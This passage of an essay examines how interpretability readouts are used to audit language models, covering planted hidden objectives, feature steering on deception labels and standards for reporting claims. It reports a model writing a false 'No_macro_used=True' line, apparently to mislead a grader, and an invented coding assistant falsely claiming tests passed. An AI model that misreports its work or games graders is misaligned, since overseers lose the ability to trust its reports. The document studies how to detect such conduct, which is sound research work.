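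The source of the information in the explanations is also unclear. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned the content of the invented documents and might have mentioned reward models from that knowledge alone. This might not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the model under investigation, but the explanations would then be poor evidence about particular activations. The difference between layers is some evidence against this possibility. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier work had likewise found no feature for reward-model bias at later layers. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5 and see whether its explanations still mention reward models.

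Even if the explanations were accurate, the audit shows only how well agents find a hidden objective that exists. An auditor also needs to know how often they would report one that does not. Suppose that one model in a hundred has a hidden objective, and that agents report one in 80% of such models and in 10% of the others. The share of correct reports is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 7\%$$

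Success with a planted objective is therefore a good reason to use NLAs to find leads, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular lead. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a model on the market has no planted fact to check against.

### A false statement in a script

Anthropic found such a case while auditing Claude Mythos Preview before release. In a training transcript, the model had to complete a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

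The script shows that the line is false. The readout adds a motive, which is harder to establish. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that flips two coins. The first decides whether it trades on inside information, and the second decides whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it will trade and keep quiet, so a method based only on behaviour will classify it as deceptive, although nothing in it aims to deceive. To justify calling a system deceptive, researchers have to show that an aim to deceive helped cause its behaviour, whether that aim came from the system itself or from instructions.

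Mythos Preview could have written the line as a statement of intent and then failed to keep to it, which would be careless but not deceptive. Researchers could test whether the model was writing for a grader by telling it that no grader will read the script. If the false line becomes rarer, that supports the explanation, and if nothing changes, the explanation is probably wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with their experiment on rewards for even numbers, but they ran it on Opus 4.6, so it shows at most that a related model can respond to information about a reward without mentioning it.

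### How companies describe readouts

AI companies report such findings in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) described its use of activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in the alignment assessment as an experiment with practical tools. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company described looking inside the model for "signatures" of concerning behaviour. A signature tends to accompany a behaviour, so calling a finding a signature is a weaker claim than calling it a "belief" or "intention".

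Announcements describe readouts less carefully than technical papers do. Šekrst and Geld contrast the technical paper on NLAs with Anthropic's announcement, which presented NLAs as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text. News reports then described the method as revealing what AI models actually think. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such reports will treat an explanation as testimony, and the lack of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

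Evidence that needs no label can count for more in an overall judgement. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### A disputed deception label

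For the main comparison in their study of consciousness claims, Berg and colleagues randomly chose two to four features from a set labelled as related to deception and role-play. They turned the chosen features all down or all up while Llama 3.3 70B attended to its own focusing. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features turned down and 16% of the 50 trials with them turned up.

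Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were only playing a conscious character, turning up the role-play and deception features should produce more claims of consciousness, not fewer. They write that the result, taken at face value, suggests the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They also steered the same features while the model answered 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and it scored higher with them turned down in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

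Two further checks count against simpler explanations. Steering had little effect on whether the model would produce violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages, so the features do not seem to control its trained restrictions in general. After prompts on other subjects, including one on consciousness as a concept, the model did not claim experience whether the features were turned up or down, so turning them down does not just make the model say yes.

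The test of truthfulness is less relevant than it looks, because repeating a misconception is usually a mistake, not a lie. The gap between the two scores also doesn't show whether turning the features down made the model more truthful or turning them up made it less truthful. Some labels fit the steering results badly. One describes the assistant as actively playing a character, and another concerns concealing its artificial nature. Yet with such features turned up, the model gave answers such as "I am a machine processing language, not experiencing", which openly states that it is artificial. Berg and colleagues can reply that the denials are a performance, but the result is at least as compatible with the labels being wrong.

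A critic on the technology site Habr asked whether the researchers had disabled "deception" or something else entirely. DeLeeuw and colleagues found some evidence that supports this doubt. Steering more than 100 features related to deception did not stop the lies in their game, though that is a different task.

The same 96% and 16% support different conclusions under different labels:

| What the features track | What "yes" means when they are turned down | Another effect to look for |
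|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model gives its sincere answer, which may still be mistaken. | It stops lying about other things, such as its role in a game. |
| Playing a character | The model drops a role, possibly that of an AI assistant that denies having experiences. | It becomes worse at playing characters that users assign to it. |
| Standard disclaimers about being an AI | The model goes on in the style of the prompt because no disclaimer interrupts it. | It stops adding disclaimers in conversations about other subjects. |

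Berg and colleagues mention another possibility, which correct labels would not rule out. The model might imitate how people describe their experiences without representing the imitation internally as role-play. In that case, features for deception and role-play would not detect it.

Press coverage left out most of these alternatives. Live Science's headline, *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious*, presented the labelled features as an ability to lie. The article itself described them more carefully, as settings associated with deception and role-play.

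*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of a conclusion that depends on a label. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers a person's sex from their profession. Or it might respond to men, and only express a sex the model has already determined. Only the first would be evidence of bias. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish the two, so researchers would have to test sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse.

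### Published standards for reporting

Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is *falsifiable* if a test could show it is wrong, and *reproducible* if it holds across repeated runs and on inputs unlike those it came from. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat transcripts but that failed to carry over to web text. A claim is *predictive* if it can be used to predict problems that nobody has yet observed. By these criteria, "the measure is higher in evaluations than in ordinary use" is a good claim, because a new set of transcripts could refute it. "The model believes it is in a test" becomes falsifiable only when someone states what would count against it, such as a low reading after the model is credibly told it is being tested. It becomes predictive only if researchers name in advance the situations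 in which this belief will change what the model does.

Šekrst and Geld set three conditions for free-text explanations. *Independence* requires a check that could refute the explanation and that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. *Reference* requires separate fields for the words that identify an activation and the words that describe what it does, because the reconstruction score supports only the identifying words. *Stakes* requires stronger evidence when acting on a false explanation would do more harm. For exploratory work, they think a known error rate and separate fields are enough. In an audit, they want a claim about a state's role to pass an intervention test before it enters the record.

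They also want reports to state how often the verbalizer's checkable claims are false, and to treat this rate as a lower bound on the error rate for claims that nobody can check. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the Opus 4.6 NLA was wrong about details far more often than about themes, and it is unclear whether "the model suspects a test" is a theme or a detail. Treating the rate as a lower bound also assumes that claims about hidden processes are no more reliable than claims about the text, which is plausible but untested.

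These proposals complement the statistical framework of Méloux and colleagues, which treats an explanation as an estimate to be reported with its uncertainty and compared with a null. That framework suits labels with numerical scores, while Šekrst and Geld offer more guidance on unscored sentences. Lee and colleagues set the most general standard but do not specify the form of the report.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) show how to limit a claim based on a readout. They built a monitor by training probes on SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs to use an external tool, such as a search or a payment system, and how risky its next action is. They then set the most important features to zero and ran the probes again. They write that a change in a probe's prediction is evidence about how their monitor works, not about how the model decides. To learn about the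 model, they would have to change the features while it generates its answer.

They also report that a probe on the raw activations predicted better than one on SAE features. They prefer the SAE probe because an auditor can inspect the labelled features and trace a warning to them. Giving up predictive performance for this is reasonable only if the labels are right, and a language model wrote the labels from top-activating examples.

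The stakes condition can be made more precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a readout's claim is true, $c$ the cost of acting on the claim if it is false, and $m$ the cost of not acting if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

A readout can easily be strong enough to start an investigation but far too weak to end one. Suppose missing a case of sabotage is 99 times as bad as investigating needlessly. An auditor should then investigate if the probability of sabotage is above 1%, so even a poor readout can be useful. Now suppose she wants to release a model because a readout suggests it is safe. If releasing an unsafe model is 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, she needs to be more than 99% sure the model is safe.

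### One finding at six levels of claim

In an invented example, a coding assistant writes "All tests passed" without running any tests. An auditor finds that a feature is active on the word "passed". She could report this at any of the six levels of claim, and each level needs evidence that the previous one does not.

| Level of claim | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | "At layer 20, on the word 'passed' in transcript 31, the model computed the stored vector." | The model version, the exact text and the number format, so that others can repeat the run |
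| Coefficient | "In dictionary D, feature 18,204 has a value of 4.2 for this vector." | The dictionary's size, training text and scaling, the reconstruction error at this token, and whether the feature reappears with other random seeds |
| Pattern | "In 2,000 new coding transcripts, the feature was active on 81% of false claims of finished work and 3% of true ones." | Examples from the whole range of activity, inactive passages, and a score that reflects how rare false claims are |
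| Meaning | "The feature tracks false claims of finished work." | Hard negatives such as honest reports of failed tests, a comparison with rival labels, and a score well above those for shuffled labels and randomised networks |
| Role | "Removing the feature reduced false claims from 40% to 22% on prompts that invite them." | An intervention on the model itself, a null that removes random features of similar strength, and a check for damage to true claims |
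| Belief | "The model knew that the tests had not run and meant to mislead the user." | A state that differs between tests that ran and tests that did not, whatever the model writes, a change in its claims when only the user's ability to check them changes, and evidence against carelessness and habit |

The label "deception" would be wrong at the fourth level even if all of these results were real. The transcripts separate false claims from true ones, but they do not separate lies from mistakes. If removing random features left the rate of false claims at 39%, the auditor could write:

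> Feature 18,204 (layer 20, dictionary D) tracks false claims of finished work in English coding transcripts. It was active on 81% of such claims and 3% of true ones. Removing it reduced false claims from 40% to 22% on prompts that invite them, while removing random features reduced them to 39%. We have not tested other languages or tasks, and we do not know whether the feature distinguishes lies from mistakes.

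The percentages still depend on the setting. If one claim in fifty is false in ordinary use, only about 36% of the feature's alarms will be correct. That is enough to justify checking the test log after each alarm, which takes seconds. When the feature is inactive, the probability that a claim is false falls from 2% to about 0.4%, or one in 250. Checking those claims too is worthwhile only if missing a false one would be at least 250 times as bad as doing a check, which is unlikely for a personal website and very likely for the software in a medical device.
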